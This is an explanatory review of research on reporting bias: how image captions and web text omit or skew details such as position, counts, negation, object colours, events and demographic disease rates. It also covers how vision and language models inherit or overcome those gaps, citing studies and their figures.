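Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of information that captions tend to omit: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before the picture or will happen after it. People have ordinary conversational reasons for each omission. "A cat left of a dog" emphasizes the cat in a way that "a cat and a dog" does not, and leaves it unclear whose left the writer means. "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" and seldom tells the reader anything useful. Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat unless someone might expect parrots.

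To estimate how rare such content is, the researchers searched captions for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". They then read 100 matches for each kind of information in each collection to see how many really described the picture. "Jeans under $25", for example, contains the spatial word "under" but doesn't describe where the jeans are. The researchers calculated these estimates by multiplying the share of captions that matched a keyword by the share of matches that were genuine.

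| Captions | Spatial (%) | Counting (%) | Negation (%) | Temporal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, from web pages | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO, by paid annotators | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The estimates depend on short keyword lists. The spatial list had only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so it missed captions that used "behind" or "next to". Even if the true share were several times higher than 0.1%, captions would still almost never mention a spatial relation, although nearly any photograph of two or more things has one to describe. Nobody could state a true rate for negation, because every picture lacks countless things.

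LAION has about two billion English captions, so even 0.1% of them is about two million examples. That may or may not be enough for a model to learn a skill when the examples are scattered among so many others.

Machine-written captions have the same gaps as human ones, plus errors of their own. Much of LLaVA-1.5's training data came from GPT-4, which was instructed to include object counts and relative positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the LLaVA-1.5 data, more than in COCO, but only about half of these matches were genuine. Many of the rest were wrong descriptions, such as "left of" where "right of" was correct. Negation and time, which were not in the instructions, remained rare. GPT-4 learned mainly from human writing, so its captions repeat people's omissions.

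### Asking for the missing details

These collections contain different pictures, so the differences between their captions could come from the pictures as much as the instructions. To control for this, Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing projects (COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, a collection made for Molmo), and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of information. Captions had to be at least eight words long. The table shows how many of the 100 captions in each set contained each kind of information.

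| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Negation appeared in 52 captions under the new instructions, compared with 2 under COCO's, and temporal content appeared in 44, compared with 2. The pictures were identical, so the increase must come from how readily people recorded these details. The increase also shows that the details were not too hard to describe. Counts and positions increased under LLaVA-1.5's and PixMo's instructions, which asked for them, but temporal content did not. The new instructions produced slightly less spatial content than PixMo's, but with 100 captions this difference could easily be chance.

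Asking for longer captions adds only some of the missing information. When the researchers used COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, 10 of 50 captions had spatial content and 25 had counts, about double the previous rates. None had negation or temporal content.

The instructions work much like eBird's complete checklist, since both get people to record things they would normally leave out. But unlike a checklist of birds, a list of what is absent from a picture can't be nearly complete. An annotator who must mention something absent will probably choose something a reader might expect, such as people on an empty beach, so these captions could teach a model how negation works but not how often things are absent.

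Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a full training set this way, so they instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model with 13 billion parameters, on about 26,000 examples. In one version, 39% of the examples involved counting, the same rate as under the new instructions. In the control version, 6.9% did. The original model scored 49.8% on a counting test, the control version 50.7%, and the version with more counting 54.4%, a gain over the control of 3.7 points, or about 19 of the test's 507 images. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of counting questions, so the experiment does not show how well captions written under the new instructions would work.

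### Can more data make up for the gaps?

According to Kamath and colleagues, larger models and datasets will not solve the problem, because people keep leaving out the same kinds of information as a dataset grows. Their main evidence comes from 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open model trained to match pictures with captions. The versions differed in model size, amount of data (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion images) and length of training.

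The researchers tested each version on four multiple-choice tasks, one for each kind of information. Increasing the scale did not improve performance on spatial relations or time. It helped very slightly on negation, but the projected error stayed near 87%. Each negation question offered four captions saying that an object is *not* something, and three of them denied a feature that was plainly visible. A model that ignores the word "not" tends to pick these wrong captions, so it does worse than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Counting improved with scale, but if the trend continued, reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

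This is good evidence about OpenCLIP, but the claim about scale is broader. OpenCLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image from a batch. If only one caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, the model can match it without learning which animal is on the left. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this, so the training method may contribute to the poor spatial results as much as the captions do. Models that generate text have to predict every word of a caption, including "left". LLaVA-1.5 is one of these, and increasing its size from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its spatial score from 38% to 62%, although its other scores barely changed.

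The link between training data and skill is mostly a loose correlation. Negation is about ten times as common as temporal content in Molmo's training data. Yet Molmo's stronger version scored 41% on negation, where guessing gives 25%, and 81% on temporal content, where guessing gives 50%. That is about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score on negation, and about three-fifths on temporal content. LLaVA-1.5 had a larger share of spatial captions than Molmo but did worse on spatial relations, possibly because Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects. Only the fine-tuning experiment varied the data while holding the model fixed, and changing the data had a small effect.

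Several models from 2024 did well on some of the tests. GPT-4o scored 92% on spatial relations, 91% on counting and 95% on time. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98% on spatial relations. Such a high score from a small model suggests that better data or training mattered more than scale, which would support Kamath and colleagues' recommendation to collect data deliberately. But the training data of these models is wholly or partly secret, so outsiders cannot check this. Negation was difficult for all of them, and the best score was 65%, from OpenAI's o1. The study appeared in February 2026 but tested no model newer than 2024, so its scores do not show how current models perform.

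Newer evidence suggests that the expectations a model gets from text can still override a picture. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, gave small open models, mostly from 2025, a picture and a sentence with a missing word. In one example, the picture showed women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, and the sentence was "Some women are playing __ on the beach". A model that relies on the text will answer "volleyball".

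The researchers looked at cases where a model gave a wrong answer from the text alone and kept it after seeing the picture. When asked directly, four models recognised the correct relationships in these pictures 74% to 89% of the time, but rejected a false one, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. In cases where the picture had led the model to correct its answer, the models rejected false relationships 53% to 61% of the time. Choosing cases by whether the final answer was wrong would produce some difference between the two groups, but the difference was much larger for rejecting false relationships than for recognising correct ones.

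Fang and colleagues also had people judge how many of the visual clues relevant to the answer were already in the sentence. Four of the five models answered correctly more often when the sentence covered more of these clues. All five answered correctly less often when they more strongly preferred the wrong word based on the text alone. These results concern the text a model receives with a question, not the captions in its training data, and they do not test the four skills directly. But they show that a model can recognise what is in a picture and still answer according to what usually happens in text.

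### Missing skills and shifted base rates

Uneven choice of subjects and missing details in captions tend to cause different faults in a model. If people photograph gannets far more readily than robins, a model still gets plenty of examples of both, so it can learn to tell them apart, but it will misestimate how common each one is. For example, Basu and colleagues report that when a prompt names no country, Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator trained on LAION's English captions, produces too many pictures that resemble the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India.

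If captions almost never say what is to the left of what, a model has few examples from which to learn the relation. Knowing how often cats are really to the left of dogs would not help a model that cannot tell left from right. Colour is an intermediate case because people seldom write that a banana is yellow, but a model can learn "yellow" from other objects and apply it to bananas, which is why Kamath and colleagues set colour aside. What "before" looks like varies between events, so a model learns less about one event from examples of another.

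When hardly anyone photographs or labels a subject, such as a person using a microwave, a model can underestimate how common it is and can also have too few examples to recognise it. Both problems affect counting. Annotators give exact numbers for small groups but write "several" for larger ones, so captions contain few examples of large numbers and make small numbers seem more common than they are. Models are better at counting small groups. Kamath and colleagues noticed that pictures with more than two of the same object were also less common in their sample, so some of the shortage comes from the images.

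Uneven choice of subjects and missing caption details need different corrections. If a collection has enough examples of each subject, giving less weight to the over-photographed ones could bring their shares closer to the real ones. Reweighting would not add information about where things are to the captions. Annotators given new instructions can add those details, but only for photographs that people have already chosen to take.

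## Do language models learn what is typical or what is talked about?

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in the text of Google Books. A language model that copied these counts would give green as the usual colour of bananas. But its training text also contains recipes, descriptions of ripening fruit and plain statements that bananas are yellow, so it could still give the right answer. Researchers have tested models on everyday knowledge, including common actions, the colours of objects and who usually does what to whom. Many of these models are now obsolete, but the experiments help explain when a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text and when it is more accurate than they are.

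### Common actions and rare ones

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of breathing and murder and added language models to it. They used US statistics to estimate how often various events, from blinking to being murdered, happen in a person's lifetime. They then counted phrases such as "person is eating" in the Google collection that Gordon and Van Durme had used, and had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 fill the gap in sentences such as "The person is __".

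The models estimated the frequencies of blinking and eating more accurately than the text counts did, but not those of breathing and thinking. They also overestimated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. BERT's most probable verb after "The person is" was "killed", at 7.5%. Overall, all three models were further from the real frequencies than the text counts were. Shwartz and Choi measured this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. It was 2.94 for the text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

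The kind of text each model trained on may explain some of the errors. BERT overestimated how often people die, and it trained on Wikipedia, where many articles are about dead people. RoBERTa, which trained on web pages, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

The wording of the test also biases the results against the models. People seldom write "blinking" after "The person is", so a model can be right to give the word a low probability there, regardless of what it has learned about how often people blink. The method of choosing words from a model's probabilities affects the output too. Given "The man turned on the faucet" and asked for the result, the largest GPT-2 produced "water gushed out of the sink" with one method and "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere" with another.

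### The usual colour of things

Paik and colleagues measured what is typical more directly, by having online workers rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours and converting the ratings into shares. They found that 198 objects have one usual colour (carrots), 208 have a few (apples) and 115 can be almost any colour (shirts). In Google Books, writers state a colour least often when readers could guess it. A colour word came with 5.6% of mentions of the single-colour objects and 20.3% of mentions of the any-colour ones.

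The researchers then had 14 text-only models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are __". These models had mostly learned how people write about colour. Their answers had an average correlation of about 63 with the text counts and only 40 to 43 with people's ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement.

The ratings are only a rough guide to real frequencies. Workers chose an average of 6.2 colours per object, and the ratings put lemons at only 73% yellow. The data are more reliable for identifying an object's most common colour than for estimating each colour's share.

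*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger text models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the same objects. The prompt began "It is known that most", named the object and left the colour blank. The table shows how often the top answer matched the colour people rated most common. The PaLM and GPT-3 figures come from prompts that included five solved examples.

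| Source | Parameters | All objects (%) | Single-colour objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 63.1 | 82.3 |

The table's figures for RoBERTa are favourable because they come from Paik and colleagues, who used the best of several phrasings for each object. With Liu and colleagues' single phrasing and no examples, RoBERTa scored 7.3% across all objects, below the 9% expected from guessing among 11 colours.

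As PaLM grew, its correlation with people's ratings rose from about 52 to 66, while its correlation with the text counts fell from 62 to 60. Liu and colleagues looked at ten wrong answers from the largest PaLM on single-colour objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others, such as yellow mangoes and white sinks, were debatable.

By contrast, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* that larger models did no better on colour, shape, material or object size. But their text models were BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, all far smaller than the smallest PaLM, so they could not have seen the improvement later found in larger models. Liu and colleagues tested only colour, so their result does not settle whether larger models also do better on shape or material.

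### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

An object's colour is one fact, but there are too many possible events for a corpus to describe them all. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can tell which events are plausible. The revised paper covers five base models, which had only been pretrained, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023).

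One study compared the probabilities that language models gave to two sentences made of the same words. In 128 pairs, swapping the nouns usually made the event impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 pairs, the swap only made the event unlikely, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny". The models gave the possible event the higher probability in 93% to 98% of the first group, and the likely event the higher probability in 74% to 84% of the second. People's ratings matched the expected answer in 100% of the first group and 95% of the second. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people.

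Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one cause, because it narrows the gap between likely and unlikely events in text, while impossible events hardly appear there at all. The paper does not test this explanation, and the experiment could detect only a very strong bias. Suppose that nannies tutor boys 100 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but that people are 20 times as likely to write about a boy tutoring a nanny when it happens. The text will still describe nannies tutoring boys five times as often as the reverse. A model that reproduced these frequencies would pick the right sentence as more likely, but it would estimate that the boy is the tutor in 17% of cases, when the true figure is 1%.

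Another explanation in the paper is that models learn a rule about verbs. A verb such as "bought" needs a subject that can act, and nearly all writing obeys this rule, so a model can learn it from text without knowing how often anything happens. The nanny and the boy can both act, so the rule doesn't show which is the more likely subject. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible events using a model's internal representations. It worked almost perfectly on new sentences of the same kind but did worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. That fits the idea that the models had learned the rule separately from how likely events are.

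### When the impossible word fits the topic

Models' success with impossible events depended heavily on the choice of words. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested dozens of base models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, on sentences that differed by one word. One sentence began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and had five possible endings. "Doctor" is typical, "patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible. Only "doctor", "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic of the sentence.

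The table shows how often the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability. Each row covers 154 English pairs, and the examples are all endings of this one sentence.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range across models (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 95–100 | 100 |
| Doctor | Medication | 86–98 | 98 |
| Patient | Stamp | 87–99 | 97 |
| Patient | Medication | 69–79 | 79 |
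| Guest | Stamp | 68–85 | 79 |
| Guest | Medication | 17–43 | 31 |

When only the impossible word was related to the topic, as in the last row, every model chose the impossible sentence more than half the time. Accuracy in Mandarin was similarly low, at 22% to 50%. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from different stages of training. Accuracy on the other comparisons improved with training, but on this one it stayed at or below chance, and larger versions did no better than smaller ones.

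Two tendencies are enough to explain this pattern. A word becomes more probable when it is related to the words before it, and a word for a living being becomes more probable where the verb needs one. Suppose, for illustration, that the first tendency makes a word 20 times as probable and the second makes it 5 times as probable. If "stamp" scores 1, then "guest" scores 5, "medication" 20 and "patient" 100. "Patient" scores higher than both impossible words, "stamp" and "medication", but "guest" scores higher than only "stamp".

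The same tendencies explain Kauf and colleagues' results. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so word association doesn't favour either very much, but the model rates the first as more likely because its buyer is alive. Neither tendency helps the model choose between "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", since the words are the same and both people are alive. For that, it needs some knowledge of who usually tutors whom.

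Michaelov and colleagues' statistical analysis supports the role of association. Models made more errors when the impossible word was more closely related to the sentence, even after the analysis controlled for how typical the events and how common the words were.

This fault is separate from reporting bias. Even a corpus that described events exactly as often as they happen would mention cures and medications together, so correcting for how likely events are to be recorded would not remove it. The test also measures what a model predicts in text. Hardly anyone would write that a guest or a medication discovered a cure, and a model that gives the medication sentence a higher probability might still answer correctly if asked which event was possible.

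### What descriptions of people leave out

When people describe each other, they tend to mention whatever departs from what they consider normal. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives the example of two captions for photos of girls in pink dresses, one describing "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl." The first caption leaves out the girl's race, presumably because its writer took being white for granted. Linguists call an attribute "unmarked" when it goes without saying.

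Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez first looked for this in 20 billion words of online news, mostly from American sources. "Black" came before 1.6% of uses of "woman" and "white" before 0.48%, although white people greatly outnumber Black people in the United States. "Asian" came before "woman" almost three times as often as before "man". Across all the groups, larger ones tended to get more mentions (rank correlation 0.67), but mentions were far from proportional to population (linear correlation 0.21).

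To test models, they collected 28,500 sentences from the web containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man" and inserted descriptions such as "Asian" or "bisexual". They then measured how much each insertion raised the sentence's perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the words lower probabilities. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on race, and Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on sexuality and gender identity.

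Adding a description raised the perplexity in every case, but the average increase was smaller for women than for men in all six models. The difference was especially large for "Asian", as it was in the news. The sentences about women and men were separate samples, though, so differences in subject matter could explain part of the gap.

The evidence for an unmentioned norm is less clear. If models had learned that people rarely mention being white, "white" should raise perplexity more than other racial terms do. Instead, "white" and "black" both raised it less than the others, which Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez attribute to the American habit of discussing race in terms of those two groups. Perplexity was lower for "asexual" than for "allosexual", which describes someone who is not asexual, but this is weak evidence because "allosexual" is such a rare word. Perplexity was about the same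 for "transgender" and "cisgender".

### How a model can do better than the counts

Counting word pairs ignores the rest of the sentence. People may often write "green banana", but they seldom write that most bananas are green, and a model can learn this difference. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing one word of their prompt to GPT-3. It named the most common colour 55.5% of the time with "most", 46.3% with no such word, 27.3% with "some" and 22.5% with "few". GPT-3 had therefore learned something about which colours are usual, as well as which ones occur.

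The largest PaLM's score on all objects also rose from 42.6% to 64.9% when the prompt included five solved examples before the question. The examples taught it little about the other objects, so most of the gain must have come from showing it what kind of answer to give. A biased answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the right information.

It is less clear how the larger models acquired that information. They may combine indirect evidence from many contexts, or they may have memorised more of the longer passages that state an object's usual colour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these explanations. That would require searching the models' training text for such passages, and they used Google Books instead.

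Further training can also change a model's answers, though the effect depends on the data. Shwartz and Choi trained BERT further on 1.2 million Wikipedia sentences with the colour words hidden, which raised its accuracy on new sentences from 52% to 69%. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the hidden word, and the most common colour for "banana" in those sentences was green. The training made the model better at predicting the text, but did not necessarily teach it what colour bananas usually are.

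Paik and colleagues used people's ratings as the target instead. They left each model unchanged and trained a small network to predict the ratings from the model's internal representations, then tested the network on objects left out of its training. As the number of training objects rose from 13 to 311, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 41 to 54 for GPT-2 and from 43 to 55 for RoBERTa. Some of that gain may come from learning which colours are common in general, but the result suggests ratings of a few hundred objects can improve estimates for others, at least in small models.

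Kauf and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues both left out models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, because they wanted to know what models learn from predicting text. Their scores therefore cannot show how an assistant would do on the same sentences.

Pictures can provide information that writers leave out. Paik and colleagues ran a test with 311 training objects. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, reached a correlation of 64, about nine points above the best text-only model. Zhang and colleagues found that, for single-colour objects, the most common colour in labelled photographs matched people's first choice 80% of the time, compared with 36% for the most common colour in Wikipedia.

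But photographs have their own mix of subjects. In Zhang and colleagues' data, most of the mice were computer mice, which are usually black. The people rating "mouse" most often chose white or grey, probably because they were thinking of the animal.

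## How well do models know the statistics of real populations?

People's ratings are only a rough guide to how often bananas are yellow, but large surveys give good estimates of how many Americans smoke, own a home or have diabetes. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used ten US datasets to test whether language models know such figures. The datasets cover jobs and income, health (two surveys), medical care, drug use, household finances, political views, college degrees, occupations and arrests.

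The researchers made 169 tasks from these data. The 75 simpler ones are about how one thing varies with one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. The 94 harder ones break down a yes-or-no outcome by two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

They asked about each figure in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice question about a single person, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" They took the model's estimate from the relative probabilities it gave the answer letters, so a model that gave "yes" 0.01 and "no" 0.03 was estimating 25%. In the second, they asked the model for the probability directly, with a choice of 0%, 100% or one of twenty five-point ranges in between.

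### How the score works

For each task, Plečko and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from the survey's, giving larger groups more weight. They then compared this error with that of a baseline that knows almost nothing:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ baseline's error), with a minimum of 0.

The baseline gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second baseline predicts 0% or 100% for everyone, whichever is nearer the overall rate, and the score uses the baseline with the smaller error. A score of 100 means the model's error is no larger than the survey's sampling error could produce. The survey could still be wrong, since people may not admit to using drugs.

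The table applies the formula to an invented population with two equally large groups.

| Estimates of diabetes | Younger group (%) | Older group (%) | Average error (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 4 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 0% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| True average for everyone | 12 | 12 | 8 | 33 |
| Too high for both groups | 12 | 36 | 12 | 0 |

The estimates in the last row correctly put the older group at much higher risk but still score 0. A low score therefore means a model's figures are unreliable, though they may still rank the groups correctly.

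### What the models scored

The best open models had these average scores:

| Tasks | From answer probabilities | From asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| 75 simpler | 22 | 41 |
| 94 harder | 17 | 33 |

On 63 of the harder tasks, Plečko and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, for the probabilities directly. Both did better than the open models. But a baseline that gave every group the true overall average scored 46 on these tasks, about as well as the models or better. The baseline had an advantage, though, because it took the average from the survey itself, while the models had to supply both the average and the differences between groups.

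The researchers gave GPT-4.1 web search for 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. This is a narrow test, since eight of the tasks concerned marijuana, two health insurance and one smoking. Some improvement could also have gone undetected because scores cannot fall below 0. If 92% of people have insurance, for example, the baseline guess of 100% is wrong by only 8 points, so a model that cut its average error from 20 points to 10 would still score 0.

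Models did best on arrests, census data, college degrees and occupations. Government websites publish the exact figures for arrests, degrees and occupations, so the models may have learned them from tables. Plečko and colleagues found no signs that two models had memorised the questions, because the models scored no higher when they were more certain of their answers. But a model could learn a table of arrests without seeing a question about it.

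GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Three studies from 2026 still found large errors, although they used different tests. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that gives every group the centre of the survey's answers. The baseline was more accurate than the median model on every question, and models beat it in only 157 of 4,440 subgroup scores (3.5%). In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models produced 28,800 simulated responses to a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The simulated scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every group that the researchers could compare with a national survey.

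Models do capture some broad differences. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) reports that simulated residents of Colorado were generally healthier, richer and better educated than those of Mississippi, as in reality. But too many of the simulated people had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and too few had private insurance or were uninsured.

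### Why a wrong base rate matters

Plečko and colleagues give the example of a user with persistent fatigue who wonders whether she has diabetes. She tells a model that she is 45, does not smoke and has a body mass index of 29, and asks for the baseline probability that someone like her has the disease.

Suppose the true figure is 8%, and that fatigue is twice as common in people with diabetes as in similar people without it. Her odds of having diabetes are 8 to 92 before considering the fatigue, which doubles them to 16 to 92, or about 15%. With the same reasoning, a model that starts from 24% gets 39%, and one that starts from 2% gets 4%, in which case she may decide not to get tested. Both estimates are off by a factor of two or more, even though the model is right about what fatigue implies.

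Reporting bias could raise the model's estimate of how often diabetes causes fatigue. People who learn that diabetes caused their fatigue have more reason to write about it, while tired people whose blood tests are normal seldom do. But a high estimate would not prove that reporting bias was the cause.

### Disease mentions, real rates and model answers

Testing whether reporting bias is the cause requires the real rates, the frequencies in the training text, and the model's answers, all for the same population. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) came closest to having all three in *Cross-Care*. They counted how often each of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English pretraining corpus. For 15 of the diseases, they found consistent, age-adjusted real rates in a national health survey.

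They then had models score ten sentences, such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic", for each combination of disease and group, and ranked the groups by average score. Some of the models, the Pythia and Mamba families, had trained only on the Pile, so the researchers knew exactly what text these models had learned from.

White people were the most frequently mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases, but Indigenous people had the highest actual rates for 10 of the 15 diseases with data. This contrast exaggerates the distortion because the number of mentions, unlike the rate, depends on a group's size. If everyone with diabetes were equally likely to be mentioned, white people would still get the most mentions because they have the most cases.

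It is fairer to compare a group's share of mentions with its share of cases. Multiplying each group's diabetes rate by its share of the population gives a rough estimate of its share of cases. The table uses counts and rates from Chen and colleagues, and census figures from *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), a similar study of another corpus. Shares of cases and mentions are out of the total for these five groups.

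| Group | Share of population (%) | Diabetes rate (%) | Share of cases (%) | Share of mentions (%) | Mentions ÷ cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8 | 8.6 | 50 | 48 | 0.95 |
| Black | 12.1 | 13.1 | 16 | 27 | 1.7 |
| Hispanic | 18.7 | 13.2 | 25 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Asian | 5.9 | 11.4 | 7 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Indigenous | 0.7 | 23.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

White people's share of mentions is close to their share of cases. Hispanic people have the largest shortfall, with about a quarter of the cases but only 9% of the mentions. These comparisons are rough because the rates are adjusted for age, the Pile includes text from outside the United States, and the counts include phrases such as "white blood cells", which software was too slow to exclude from so much text. A disease and a group can also appear close together without the writer connecting them.

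Chen and colleagues found that the Pythia and Mamba models' rankings were almost unrelated to the real rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated, was near zero. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the mention counts, especially for gender, which is some evidence that the text influenced them.

But the counts did not predict the models' answers well either. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in the counts Indigenous people held that place for 86 of the 89. Larger models followed the gender counts less closely than smaller ones. Agreement was no better for diseases that the Pile mentions often.

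Some models' rankings seem to have depended more on the name of the group than on the disease. Given English sentences, Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases. Llama 2 70B ranked Black people first for all 89 in Spanish, and white people first for all 89 in Chinese and French. The rankings did not adjust for how probable a word such as "Asian" is in similar sentences about any disease. The ten sentences also mix shares of cases ("Diabetes patients are usually white") with rates ("Diabetes is more common in white patients"), and the correct order of the groups can differ between the two.

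### What alignment training changed

Chen and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The table shows how many of the 89 diseases each model ranked Black or white people first for when tested with English sentences. It also shows how well each model's rankings agreed with the real rates for the 15 diseases with data.

| Model | Further training | Black first | White first | Kendall's tau |
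|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 70 | 19 | −0.17 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Human feedback | 86 | 3 | −0.17 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Example answers | 65 | 24 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 51 | 38 | −0.20 |
| Mistral 7B SFT | Example answers | 2 | 87 | −0.13 |
| Zephyr 7B | Preferred answers | 6 | 83 | −0.13 |

Training Mistral on example answers changed which group it ranked highest for dozens of diseases, but barely changed how well its rankings matched reality. Extra training on medical text did not fix the rankings either. Across all the models outside the Pythia and Mamba families, in four languages, the highest tau for either race or gender was 0.33 and the median was −0.05.

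### A second corpus, and hospital notes

Hansen and colleagues studied RedPajama, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens built to resemble the training data of the first Llama model. They counted words for race and gender within a 100-word window around each mention of 18 diseases. Only 8% of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby, and 43% had a gender term. Among the racial terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population, 37.7% to white people, who make up 58%, and 7.9% to Hispanic people, who make up 18.7%. Among the gender terms, 56% referred to men.

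Some of the excess for Black people could reflect real differences in disease rates, because several of the diseases are more common among them. But Hansen and colleagues compared the mentions for each disease with the racial make-up of actual patients, and found Black people over-represented for every disease except hepatitis B. They suggest that writers assume a patient is white unless they say otherwise, as the caption writers who described "a little girl" seem to have done. Uses of "black" as a colour may also inflate the count.

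They then compared the text with patients that GPT-4 invented when asked to write a case of each disease. For high blood pressure, Black people were slightly over-represented in the text and hugely over-represented in GPT-4's cases. For tuberculosis, Hispanic people were under-represented in the text but over-represented in the cases. If GPT-4 had copied the frequencies in text like RedPajama, it would have under-represented Hispanic people too. The request may explain part of the exaggeration, because a model asked for one case may describe the most typical patient every time, even if only a small majority of real patients fit that description.

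*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) also found little connection between text and answers in a model trained on hospital notes. It examined four words, including "refused" and "cooperative", for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. In 7 of the 12 combinations of word and group, the model's probabilities differed in the opposite direction from the frequencies in the corpus, which is about what chance would produce. For example, "refused" was more frequent for Black patients in the corpus, but the model gave it a lower probability for them.

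Web text clearly misrepresents who gets which disease, but these studies do not show that this causes most of the models' errors. Reporting bias could still affect a model's answers in ways the studies missed, because they counted words that appear near each other, and a model also learns from the rest of the sentence.

### Other explanations

In Plečko and colleagues' benchmark, asking for a percentage directly instead of asking about one person nearly doubled the best average score on both sets of tasks. A question about one person calls for the most likely answer, so a model that knows 20% of some group have used marijuana could reasonably be almost certain that "no" is the best guess. Its answer probabilities would then look like an estimate near 0%. This cannot explain the low scores on direct questions, although most of the models had to answer those by choosing a range without writing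 out any reasoning first.

Models can estimate proportions when the records are in the prompt. In *Beyond Facts*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 YouTube comments about a new film or song and asked what share were positive, or what share discussed each topic. GPT-5.1's estimated distributions overlapped the actual ones by 93%, compared with 65% for a baseline that gave every category an equal share. On questions that combined topic and sentiment, the overlap was 85% for GPT-5.1 and 49% for the baseline. The films and songs came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Estimating a proportion from 50 comments is much easier than learning one from text scattered across a training corpus, but the result suggests that newer models' errors about populations are not due to a general inability to express proportions.

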